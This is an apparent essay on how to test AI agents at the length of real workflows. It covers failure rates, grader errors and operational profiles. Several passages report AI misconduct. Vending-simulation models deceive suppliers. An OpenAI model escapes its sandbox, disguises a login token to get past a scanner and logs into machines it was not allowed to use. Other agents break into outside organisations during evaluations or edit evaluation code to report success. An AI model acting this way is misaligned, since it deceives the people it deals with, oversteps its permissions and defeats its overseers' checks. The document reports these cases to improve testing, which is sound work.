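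The study offers some evidence on where runs fail. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 2% and 11%. Khanal and colleagues treat this as a sign of correlated errors. But if mistakes built up during a run, the first subtask would be affected least. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks begin with harder or larger subtasks.

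There is other evidence that agents persist in their errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. The error that led to the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. When agents did respond, they never removed the error.

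Wang, Wen and colleagues looked only at failures, so they cannot say how often agents repair a mistake and go on to succeed. Their timing result also fits poorly with a risk that grows during a run. A constant risk would put the median fatal fault as early as 18% of the way through a run only if about 2% of all runs succeeded. Unless success was that rare, the riskiest decisions in those runs came near the start.

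METR's data are also evidence against a general law of faster decline. Hamilton fitted them with the curve S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ), where *s* sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if κ is below 1, success falls more slowly at long lengths than a constant rate predicts. According to Zhao, Hamilton's estimates of κ are between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

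According to Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, this means that agents do better than his constant-rate model suggested on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse than it suggested on shorter tasks. Unreviewed work falls among the shorter tasks, so the constant-rate formula is too optimistic for it. As with the earlier METR results, a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve.

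### What the variance factor adds

The four models with the highest success on the longer tiers also have the highest variance factors, between 2.37 and 2.60. The other six have factors of 1.26 or below. Khanal and colleagues conclude that a high factor is a sign of a capable model, and advise choosing models with both a high factor and high success on long tasks.

Most of this follows from the success rates alone. When each run either succeeds or fails, with probability *p* of success, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and approaches zero as success approaches 0% or 100%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded on 93.9% of runs in the two shorter tiers and 83.2% in the two longer ones. These rates give variances of 0.057 and 0.140, a ratio of 2.4, compared with a published factor of 2.6. The same calculation gives 2.4 for GLM-4.5 Air, 1.3 for Qwen3 32B and 1.0 for Mistral 24B, all matching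 the published values to within rounding. The match is less close for some other models, such as Kimi K2.5, where the calculated ratio is 2.8 and the published factor is 2.5.

Weak models have low factors because they fail nearly all long tasks, which leaves little room for variation, as Khanal and colleagues acknowledge. But an excellent model can also have a low factor. One that succeeded 94% of the time at every length would have a factor of 1. If its success rate dropped to 50% on the longer tiers, its factor would rise to 4.4. A company looking for an agent to work without review should want the model that stays at 94%, but following the advice to prefer a high factor would lead it to choose the one that drops to 50%.

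The factor also doesn't measure consistency, because it combines differences between tasks with differences between repeats of the same task. Only differences between repeats show whether an agent will get the same account right every time. Three repeats per task are enough to estimate pass^3 over a whole tier, but they give little information about any one task. An agent with a 50% chance of passing a task will pass all three repeats one time in eight.

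### Collapse and the scratchpad

The collapse detector went off most often in two of the strongest models, flagging 19% of DeepSeek V3's very long runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. It flagged no more than 4% of any other model's runs in any tier. Khanal and colleagues suggest that stronger models attempt more ambitious strategies, which sometimes get out of control. When the detector goes off, they recommend restarting the agent from the last verified point with a fresh context.

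The detector probably does not measure collapse. Five calls can exceed 1.711 bits only if they include at least four different kinds. An agent that lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests meets that condition while working well. Khanal and colleagues describe a spiralling agent as one that repeatedly calls the same tool with slightly different arguments. If the detector sorts calls by tool, such an agent has very low entropy and the detector would miss it. If the detector also counts different arguments as different kinds of call, nearly every window of ordinary work would trigger it.

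Khanal and colleagues did not compare the flagged runs with hand-labelled failures, leaving that to later work. Without that comparison, the 19% may mean only that DeepSeek V3 uses a wider mix of tools on longer tasks.

The scratchpad did not help any model on the two longest tiers. Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell by 0.14 and Mistral 24B's by 0.13, while MiniMax M2.5's did not change. The study's summary says the scratchpad hurt all ten models, but its detailed results label four as neutral. The detailed results also label the same 0.03 drop neutral for DeepSeek V3 but harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3 70B.

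Saving a note used up one of the agent's limited steps, and the notes took up room in every later prompt. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this scratchpad under these limits than against memory aids in general. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that cutting an agent's history short made success fall more steeply as tasks got longer. Agents evidently need a record of what they have done, but how to provide one without using many steps or much prompt space is still an open question.

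### Limits that weigh most on long runs

Khanal and colleagues capped the number of steps in every run, but they give the cap as 50 in one place and 70 in another. They estimate that the longest tasks need about 60 steps, so if the cap was 50, an agent working normally would have run out of steps on some of them.

Each run was also limited to 120,000 input tokens, a token being a short piece of text of up to about a word. If the count includes text that the harness sends again at each step, an agent whose context grows by 1,000 tokens per step would reach the limit after 15 steps. The harness also ended any run in which the agent made the same call three times within six steps. Each of these rules affects long tasks more than short ones, so these rules may account for part of the measured decline.

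A cap on steps can greatly lower an agent's measured success rate. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, first allowed agents 100 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 44% of tasks perfectly. With a limit of 200, it completed 76.5% perfectly. The first figure therefore understated the agent's success rate on tasks of this length by more than 30 points, and 14.5% of runs still hit the higher limit.

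Such a cap still belongs in the test if the live system will have the same one. For example, a company that plans to stop its agent after 50 steps should test it with that limit. It is a mistake to carry over a limit that someone set to save money on the experiment.

Khanal and colleagues also tested no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which they expect to be more reliable than the models they ran. Their percentages are therefore no substitute for testing a current closed model, even on similar tasks.

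### Later studies with longer versions of the same task

Comparing different tasks of different lengths doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. Later experiments have instead varied the length of one kind of task. In the tool-use test in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, an agent follows a hidden chain of linked records, opening each one to learn where the next is. The work is the same at every step, and only the number of steps changes.

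Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time on chains of 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time on chains of 8, and 13% on chains of 16. A constant failure rate per step would predict about 75% at 16 steps. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 67% at 8 steps to zero at 16, where a constant rate predicts 44%. DeepSeek V3 fell from 67% to 27%, which could be chance, since the percentages fit a sample of only 15 runs at each length. So for two of the three models, success fell faster than independent errors would predict. This is better evidence for the claim than Khanal and colleagues' own, though it comes from an artificial task and older models.

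The same study argues that the risk rises within a run, because average accuracy per step drops from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. That average includes runs where the agent has already made an error. If agents rarely recover, accuracy will drop over the run even if the chance of a *first* error stays the same. A fair test would measure how often the next step fails only in runs that are still free of errors.

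Its forecasts for other benchmarks are also unusable. From an average accuracy of 61% per step, it projects 42% success over 8 steps, but 0.61^8 is about 2%.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, lengthening tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. Each model ran every set of tasks three times. In all four settings, success held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few added subtasks on websites, and later in operating-system and database work.

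Together with the chain-following results, this means a sudden drop is a real possibility for any particular workflow, and a test that stops before the length where the drop occurs won't detect it. Wang, Bai and colleagues report the mean and spread of the three runs, so their results don't show how many tasks succeeded every time. The same is true of the results from Khanal and colleagues.

### Repeated runs of closed models on office work

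*CHI-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) does report that figure for closed models. Its 75 healthcare administration tasks take a person 21 steps on average, in a simulator with 20 applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. Each of 30 combinations of model and harness ran every task three times. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, succeeded on 28.0% of single runs and passed 18.7% of the tasks all three times.

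The results for this agent vary a great deal between the three kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Single run | At least one of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting an insurer's approval for treatment | 18.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Reviewing such requests for the insurer | 41.3% | 44% | 40% |
| Managing a patient's care | 24.0% | 48% | 4% |

The agent passed nearly the same tasks each time when reviewing requests. When managing care, it passed almost half the tasks at least once, but only one in 25 all three times. Care management looks easier for the agent than requesting approval if judged by single runs, but it is much harder if judged by the share of tasks passed all three times.

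Chen and colleagues also tested session length by having agents work through all the tasks in a single session instead of starting afresh for each one. Success fell to 3.8%, even though no individual task was longer. An agent that reconciles forty accounts in one session may likewise do much worse than its results on separate accounts suggest, because it starts the last account with whatever is left in its context from the first thirty-nine.

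## Choosing how long the test runs must be

A test run should be as long as the longest stretch the agent will work before a *checkpoint*, where a person or an automatic test verifies the work before it continues. If the accountant reads each reconciliation before payment, that stretch is one account. If the agent works through forty accounts in one session and the accountant doesn't check them until Friday, the stretch is the whole session. The performance of CHI-Bench's best agent collapsed in a single long session, which suggests that testing the forty accounts separately would not show whether the agent can handle them in one session.

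### Measuring the real cases

To find the right length, a team can work through its own records:

1. Take a random sample of the past year's cases, so that it includes month-end and year-end work. Include cases that are still open, because the longest ones are often among them.
2. Record the length of each case in human time, steps and wall-clock time. Timesheets give the first, and a few pilot runs give the second. For wall-clock time, add the waits in the records, such as the days a supplier took to answer, to the time the pilot runs took.
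3. Mark the checkpoints that will exist in live service, and find the longest stretch between two of them in each unit.
4. Decide the longest case the agent may handle, and send anything longer to a person.
5. Group the permitted cases into duration tiers, with boundaries where the work itself changes, such as the size at which currency adjustments begin. The top tier must reach the longest permitted stretch.

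For supplier accounts, the records might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Kind of account | Share of cases | Human time | Steps | Wall-clock time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 30 min | 20 | 3 min |
| Ordinary | 60% | 90 min | 60 | 8 min |
| Large, or in a foreign currency | 10% | 4 h | 200 | 30 min |
| Disputed with the supplier | 5% | 2 h | 80 | 3 days |

Which kind of account is longest depends on how length is measured. Large accounts need the most steps, while disputed ones keep the agent waiting for days, so the test has to include both.

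A table of this kind is close to what software engineers call an *operational profile*, a complete list of the things a system does with the probability of each. John Musa, who managed software work at Bell Labs in the 1970s, describes its use in StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*. In his example, a call-forwarding service at AT&T, fax calls made up 17% of use, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. Musa says the business side of a company usually has the frequencies already, from an earlier version of the product or from the case for funding it, though teams often expect trouble finding them. He thinks even a profile with errors is far better than none.

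Published benchmarks can't supply the profile, because their mix of work differs greatly from that of most companies. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to American occupations. Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of workers. They estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks involved management.

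Allocating test cases strictly by frequency leaves few for the rare kinds. Of 60 test cases, only six would be large accounts and three would be disputed ones. Musa's method gives critical operations more than their share, and a tester can do the same for long or rare cases, as long as they then weight each kind by how often it occurs when calculating the overall success rate. Suppose the agent gets 98% of small accounts right, 95% of ordinary ones, 70% of large ones and 60% of disputed ones. The weighted success rate is 91.5%. A plain average of the four figures would give 81%, and a test on ordinary accounts alone would give 95%.

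### Why human time alone misleads

Tasks that take a person equally long can require very different numbers of tool calls from an agent. In their pilot study, Khanal and colleagues found that document tasks of 45 to 60 minutes might need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person the same time needed 15 to 25. In a document task, a person spends most of the time reading, which an agent does in one call per file. In a software task, the agent has to edit, run the tests, read the errors and edit again.

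If each call has a 99% chance of being right, an agent completes 8 calls correctly 92% of the time and 25 calls 78% of the time. If a company tested its agent on hour-long document tasks and then gave it hour-long software tasks, each test run would have included perhaps a third as many actions as the real work.

A step count is also an imperfect measure of length, because one call can read a single invoice or three hundred, and the count leaves out time spent waiting. A test should therefore reach the longest length found in each of the three units, though not necessarily all in the same run.

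Most benchmarks take few steps. A conference slide from Andon Labs, reproduced in AI Engineer (2026), lists τ-bench at about 10 turns, typical Terminal-Bench tasks at 75 and its hard ones at 175. The large account in the table would take more steps than any of them.

### What appears only at full length

Some failures need a trigger that a short run never reaches.

| Problem | Why a short run misses it |
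|---|---|
| Context compaction | The harness summarises or drops older text only when the context is nearly full. An instruction or an unfinished job can disappear in the process. |
| Corrupted saved state | The agent writes notes or a progress file and relies on them later. A short run ends before it reads them back. |
| Expired credentials | A login that lasts an hour outlives an eight-minute run. |
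| Changing data | Over several hours, new invoices arrive and colleagues post entries, so the figures the agent read at the start are out of date. |
| Waits for other people | The agent has to stop, keep its place for days, and resume with a reply that may not answer its question. |
| Accumulated side effects | Draft entries, duplicate emails and locked records build up until they interfere with later work. |

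The test has to include compaction, the shortening of an agent's history to fit the context limit, because it is part of the harness. In *LH-Bench*, Gupta and Chandwani (2026) had agents build web pages from design files and produce teaching videos. These tasks routinely exceeded the context limit, so the harness had to shorten the history without losing commitments, open jobs or verified facts. They therefore evaluated both the model and how the harness handled compaction, retries and repairs.

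Quotas can cause the same problem as credentials. In a pilot study, Khanal and colleagues used three models through free accounts with daily request limits. All three accounts reached their limits after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated the models' apparent success by up to 15%. A tester who discards such runs as technical faults will overestimate an agent that has the same quota in service.

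A team can trigger some of these problems early in a run. It can issue a login that expires after two minutes, reduce the context limit so that compaction starts at step 20, or post a new invoice while the agent is working. These tests take little time and are worth doing first. They show how the agent handles one expiry or one compaction, but a run of 200 steps may involve several, with each compaction after the first working from the previous summary.

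### Simulated and real clocks

A case that lasts three days doesn't always need a three-day test. With a simulated clock, the test environment can jump ahead whenever the agent is only waiting. This is enough if the simulation includes everything that depends on time and it all behaves as it would in the real workflow. For a disputed account, the team can replay a supplier's real reply from last year and move the ledger's date forward by three days.

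Test runs must happen in real time when the workflow depends on systems that follow their own schedules. For example, a bank's website ends sessions after a set period, a nightly backup locks the ledger, and a model provider limits requests per hour. The team can't simulate such systems without knowing how they behave. Real-time runs with long waits are slow but need not be expensive, because an idle agent uses few tokens and thirty cases can wait at once.

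Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is among the longest tests that use a simulated clock. An agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, which takes about 2,000 turns according to the slide, and is scored on the money it has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version added suppliers who try to exploit the agent, late or missing deliveries, and customers who want refunds.

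OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is first on the leaderboard, averaging $15,515 over five runs, give or take $1,074. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models with six runs each. Starting from $500, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The gap of about $1,300 between the last two is smaller than the leaderboard's $2,094 margin for Claude Opus 5, so their order could be due to chance. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, about four times the best model's average.

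All three new models deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A ten-turn test would have been unlikely to reveal these deceptions, because most of them depend on a history of orders and agreements with the same supplier.

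A simulation contains only the difficulties its designers thought of. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes a real kiosk that Anthropic and the *Wall Street Journal* set up in the newspaper's offices, with one Claude agent running it and another acting as chief executive. The agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and lost the money. The best simulated results come from later models, so they can't be compared directly with the kiosk's. Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to make the second version of its simulation more lifelike. By August 2025 it had seven machines and more than 500 customers, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Other teams can also run a pilot and add each surprise to their simulator.

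Robots usually need real-world testing as well as simulation, because a simulator only approximates how objects slip and jam. Tommoro Robotics' *Habilis-β* (2026) tests a robot by having it repeat a task for an hour, starting each attempt from whatever state the last one left. Robot makers more often report single attempts from a carefully prepared start. In Tommoro's early experiments, models with high success rates on single attempts quickly got worse when they had to repeat the task.

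The protocol counts an *intervention* whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator stops it. It reports the tasks completed per hour and the mean time between interventions, which is the length of the run divided by the number of interventions. On a real logistics job, a humanoid robot using Habilis-β completed 124 tasks in the hour and averaged 137 seconds between interventions. With a competing model, π0.5, it completed 19 tasks and averaged 46 seconds.

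Habilis-β succeeded on 82.7% of attempts, but it worked fast enough that someone still had to step in about 26 times in the hour. It also matters whether the gap between interventions is measured in time or in tasks. In simulation, the gaps were similar in time, at 39 seconds for Habilis-β and 31 for π0.5, but Habilis-β completed about six tasks per intervention and π0.5 about one.

The hour-long run also consisted of many short stretches between interventions, none of them close to an hour, and an intervention could reset the scene and clear away any disorder that had built up. A factory that wanted to leave the robot alone for a shift would need a test in which the robot worked a full shift without intervention.

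### OpenAI's long-running model

Tests at the wrong length can miss problems, as a case from July 2026 shows. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. The company then let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and the model behaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught.

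In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but it followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It was running in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. After an hour, it found a weakness in the sandbox and posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon withdrew them, but other contestants had already copied the method. A half-hour test would have ended before the model got out, making it look as harmless as earlier models, which had given up on this part of the task.

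In another incident, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and reassembled them while its program was running. It wrote, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A control that approved actions one at a time did not stop the sequence because each step could look acceptable by itself.

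OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the observed failures into new tests. It found that better results on these tests correlated with safer behaviour in use. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them. A new monitor reviews the whole run for signs that the model is evading a limit, and can pause the session and alert the user. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

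To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before it could run. In another, the model had no good reason to log into other machines assigned to its user but did so anyway, and it tried and failed to get into colleagues' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks reported no serious evasion.

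This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't include the number of runs, incidents or catches. A replay is also a weak test of a monitor, because the model does not always repeat its earlier behaviour and the designers already knew about the situations. Still, the account is good evidence that long runs can produce different kinds of failure, as well as a higher rate of familiar ones. OpenAI advises that tests match both the mix and the length of runs in real use, and an operational profile measured in all three units provides both.

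### Splitting the workflow

One way to avoid long runs is to cut the workflow into short pieces and restart the agent for each one. Khanal and colleagues call this the most effective way to improve reliability. They claim that it moves the success rate on a long task towards the rate for short tasks, which for DeepSeek V3 would mean a rise from 79.8% to 92.9%.

The claim is wrong as it stands. If a task is cut into *n* independent pieces, each with success rate *p*, they all succeed with probability *p*^*n*. Khanal and colleagues divide this by *p*^(*n* − 1), which leaves *p*, but no step in the procedure corresponds to that division. With four pieces, DeepSeek V3 would finish correctly 0.929^4, or 74%, of the time, which is less than the 79.8% it achieved on whole tasks. Four pieces is also a favorable assumption, because a two-hour task cut into five-minute pieces has 24 of them, which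 lowers the success rate to 17%.

Checking the work at each boundary and retrying failed pieces raises the success rate. Suppose each attempt at a piece succeeds with probability *p*, and a check catches a share *d* of failed pieces. If the agent gets one fresh attempt at each piece the check catches, and the second result is final, each piece succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*dp*.

| Four pieces | DeepSeek V3 (*p* = 92.9%) | Qwen3 30B (*p* = 75.8%) |
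|---|---|---|
| No checks | 74% | 33% |
| Check catches 80% of failures, one retry | 93% | 67% |
| Check catches every failure, one retry | 98% | 79% |

So splitting can recover the short-task rate, but only with a fairly good check. The calculation also assumes that the check never rejects correct work, that each retry starts from a clean state, and that the retry's result doesn't depend on the first attempt. The last assumption is often false, because agents fail some cases on every attempt. Retrying those cases is useless, but the check still lets the agent hand them to a person instead of posting a wrong result.

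The content of the check's response also matters. In Gupta and Chandwani's tests, automatic checks returned a diagnosis and the required next action, and agents recovered from 70.3% of observed errors. That figure excludes undetected errors, which matter most when no person reviews the work.

A company can also test the workflow in pieces to save money, even if the live agent will work straight through. The results can be combined exactly if each piece starts where a successful run of the previous one actually ended. The chance that the whole workflow succeeds is then the chance that the first piece succeeds, times the chance that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on, whether or not the pieces are independent.

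The usual mistake when testing a workflow in pieces is to start each piece from a tidy state that the testers prepared. Suppose an agent matches invoices correctly 95% of the time. It then posts the entries correctly 98% of the time from a prepared ledger, but only 90% of the time from a ledger it matched correctly itself, because its notes are confusing. Testing with the prepared ledger would put the success rate for the whole job at about 93% (0.95 × 0.98), but the true rate is 85.5% (0.95 × 0.90).

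The starting state must include everything the agent carries forward, such as its context, saved notes, remaining quota and the age of its login. If the live harness restarts the agent with a fresh context at each boundary, most of this is easy to reproduce. Otherwise the tester has to save and restore the whole session, and even then the pieces miss changes in outside systems that take hours of real time to happen. A check at the boundary can also miss an error that does no damage until two pieces later.

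Average scores for partial completion can't replace this calculation. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026) reports results on a benchmark of 30 Android programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a completion rate of 80.9%, which measures how close each run came to a full solution, but it fully solved 40%. In the September edition, GPT-6 Astra had a slightly higher completion rate, 82.2%, but fully solved only 28%.

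ReliaSoft's *Operational Mission Profile Testing* describes a similar difficulty in equipment testing. Some programmes test the elements of a mission on separate schedules, aiming to match real conditions on average. Without a structured way to track the elements, teams find it hard to agree on how to estimate the whole system's reliability. Musa's testers first run each new test case separately, then run cases together with all the interactions of real use.

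### The cost of long runs

The main objection to full-length testing is that it takes too much time and money. At its highest effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 took 70.7 hours to run the 30 Android tasks and cost $1,575, or about 2.4 hours and $52 per task. At that price, 300 runs would cost nearly $16,000. GPT-6 Astra took about 16 minutes and cost $12.50 per task, so time and cost depend heavily on the model. Running cases in parallel shortens the elapsed time but doesn't lower the cost.

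A cheaper plan is to do most of the runs at shorter lengths, fit a curve to the results, and check its prediction with a few long runs. Suppose the agent succeeds on 97% of 45-minute cases, and results at shorter lengths fit a constant failure rate. The predicted success rate for three-hour cases is then 0.97^4, or 88.5%. If that prediction is correct, ten long runs would include four or more failures only about 2% of the time, so a team that saw four or more should reject the curve.

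Ten long runs will usually reveal a collapse in the success rate but miss a smaller shortfall. If the true success rate at three hours were 50%, they would produce at least four failures 83% of the time. If it were 75%, they would do so only 22% of the time. The plan therefore suits a workflow with a modest pass mark, or one in which a checkpoint limits the damage. When the pass mark is 99% and nobody will check the work until the end, the decision would depend almost entirely on the curve, so most of the evidence has to come from full-length runs.

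## Running the trial and scoring each run

A test run should be as close to a live run as is safe, and the scoring should fail any run that would have caused trouble in service. For the agent that reconciles supplier accounts, one run goes like this:

1. Reset the environment. Restore the ledger, mailbox and files from a saved copy, and delete anything an earlier run left behind.
2. Give the agent the permissions it will have in service, but on copies of the live systems. If the live agent will email suppliers, the test agent must be able to send email too, to a mailbox that the testers control.
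3. Introduce the kinds of fault that the live systems produce, at about the same rate, such as a timeout from the ledger or a statement with a missing page.
4. Log every instruction, tool call, response and error, with times and costs.
5. When the agent finishes or reaches a limit, compare the final state of every system it could change with the correct result.
6. Search the log for forbidden actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, even if the final state is correct.

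Without a reset, an agent may find an earlier run's output and copy it. Khanal and colleagues avoided this by giving every run a fresh copy of its files. If the live agent will keep notes from one account to the next, the testers should load a realistic set of notes at each reset.

Copies of live systems protect the company only if the agent can't get out of them. OpenAI found that in July 2026 its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An agent doing bookkeeping has less reason to attack anything, but the trial still needs containment. Test logins should not work on live systems, and someone must be able to stop every run at once.

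### Reading the log as well as the result

A run can end in the correct state even if the agent handled it badly. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller gives a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so the database ends up correct, but anyone who guessed a reference could gain access the same way.

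In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that testers need the full log to interpret a pass or a failure. The log should contain everything the agent received before it started, every step it took, its final submission, and the grader's rules and decision. Even the starting instructions can be hard to reconstruct, because the benchmark, the harness and the model's provider may each add some.

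Logs can also show why an agent fails. Kirgis and colleagues used a language model to search the logs of 13 τ-bench airline cases, in which the simulated customer keeps pushing for an exception to the rules, for runs where the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5 on the wider set, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. An airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones should expect GPT-4 Turbo to do worse than its score.

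A program can search every log for a fixed list of forbidden calls. Finding subtler breaches requires reading the logs, and using a language model to do this brings back some of the reliability problems the trial is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. They still recommend checking the model's labels against human labels, on logs that nobody used when writing the model's instructions.

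### Crashes and timeouts

A run that crashes or times out is a failure if the same could happen in service. Many benchmarks score such runs more leniently. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or comparing products. It excluded any attempt interrupted by a timeout or execution failure, and retried the task until one attempt finished without interruption.

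That rule suits a comparison of finished work, but it leaves out how often the agent fails to finish. Suppose an agent crashes in 10% of runs and succeeds in 95% of the others. Retrying each crashed run until it finishes gives a score of 95%, but a company that starts each account once gets a correct result 85.5% of the time. If the live system will restart a crashed run once, the test should too. The figure then rises to 94%, provided that crashes are independent and the restart clears away half-posted entries. Even with that lenient rule, the best two combinations in EverydayBench passed only 54.5% of tasks.

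Interruptions can also remove the hardest cases. Khanal and colleagues found that exhausted quotas did this in their pilot study, inflating success by up to 15%. They excluded 46 interrupted runs from the pilot's results and replaced the affected models before the main study. They concluded that a model is unreliable in the sense they set out to measure if quotas or unavailable servers keep it from finishing a long series of runs.

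It is fair to repeat a run that failed only because of the test equipment, such as a test server running out of disk space. The team should write down which failures qualify before the trial starts, because people look harder for equipment faults when a run fails than when it passes. It should also report how many runs it repeated, and what the success rate would be if the original runs all counted as failures.

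### Errors in the grader

The grader is the program or person that decides whether a run succeeded, and it can be wrong in both directions. If it fails a share *a* of correct runs and passes a share *b* of incorrect ones, an agent with a true success rate *p* will appear to succeed at a rate of

*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*.

When the pass mark is high, the grader has to make mistakes less often than the agent does. If the agent's true success rate is 99.74%, a grader that wrongly fails one correct run in a hundred lowers the measured rate to 98.7%. If the true rate is 98%, a grader that misses half the failed runs raises the measured rate to 99%.

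Published benchmarks often fall short of this. Kirgis and colleagues independently found faults in 25 of τ-bench's 50 airline cases, and an earlier audit had found 24. Of the 25, nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing them raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models passed all five runs on an average of only 1.6% of the faulty cases.

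*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. A customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked for the total cost of any others. Two remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The grader failed the run because it checked for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights.

All these errors made agents look worse than they were. Kirgis and colleagues began with cases that almost every agent failed, which is a good way to find correct runs that the grader rejected. That method can't find incorrect runs that the grader accepted, which are more dangerous when nobody will review the work. A team should also check a random sample of the runs that passed by hand.

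The team can run some checks on the grader before any agent runs. Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this for *DMAIC-Bench*, a test of industrial data analysis, by confirming that a reference solution got full marks on every task and that an agent that did nothing got zero. They point out that this can't reveal a rule that both the reference solution and the grader apply wrongly, so human experts separately checked the expected decisions and agreed with 55 of 60. For a reconciliation, the team could also submit ledgers with planted errors, such as a payment matched to the wrong invoice, and see whether the grader rejects them.

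Work with many acceptable results is harder to grade. Huang and colleagues wrote the success criteria before each run and let the agent choose its own answer. Programs checked arithmetic and file structure, a language model compared factual claims with the web pages the agent cited, and another step scored the quality of the result. For quality, the model's agreement with two human scorers was 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, while the two people's agreement with each other was 0.64. The model was about as good a scorer as a person, but people disagree too often on quality for either one's scores to support a pass mark of 99%.

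Correct answers also go out of date. When Huang and colleagues regraded the same outputs 30 days later, the average score had fallen from 69.0% to 61.4% because the cited pages had changed. A team should grade each reconciliation against a copy of the ledger and statements saved at the time of the run.

### Cheating

An agent can also satisfy a grader without doing the work. METR's June 2026 estimate of the 50% time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs. The estimate can be many times higher when cheating counts as success than when it counts as failure, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

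Kirgis and colleagues collected cases in which agents found the answers in blogs, took a fix from a later version of the software they were meant to repair, or changed the evaluation code to report success. In a reconciliation, an agent could post a made-up adjustment to cover any remaining difference. The balances would then match, and a grader that compared only balances would pass the run.

A run should count as a failure if the agent relied on something it won't have once deployed, such as an answer file, or broke a rule that will apply then. An unexpected method, such as downloading the supplier's own list of payments, counts as a success if it is allowed and works. Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that only outcomes matter. They reply that a test has to predict how the agent will behave elsewhere, and a shortcut that succeeds in the test may fail after a small change in the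 environment.

The testers should also look for leaks before the trial. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where Rabanser and colleagues publish their scores, lists three that they closed in their setup for GAIA, a test of general assistants. The correct answers were in a file the agent could access, file paths contained the benchmark's name, and websites hosted copies of the answers. The same audit found problems that hindered agents. A missing software component made them fail every task with an Excel file, and they had a function for reading files but none for writing them.

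### Partial credit

Partial credit helps the team find what to fix, for example when an agent matches every invoice correctly but posts the entries to the wrong period. But partial credit can't be the basis for approving unreviewed work, because the failed step may be the one that causes harm.

In one of Khanal and colleagues' software tasks, the agent must reduce the number of database queries a program makes. It earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for a fix that reduces the queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact, and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that did everything except keep the data intact would score 0.80.

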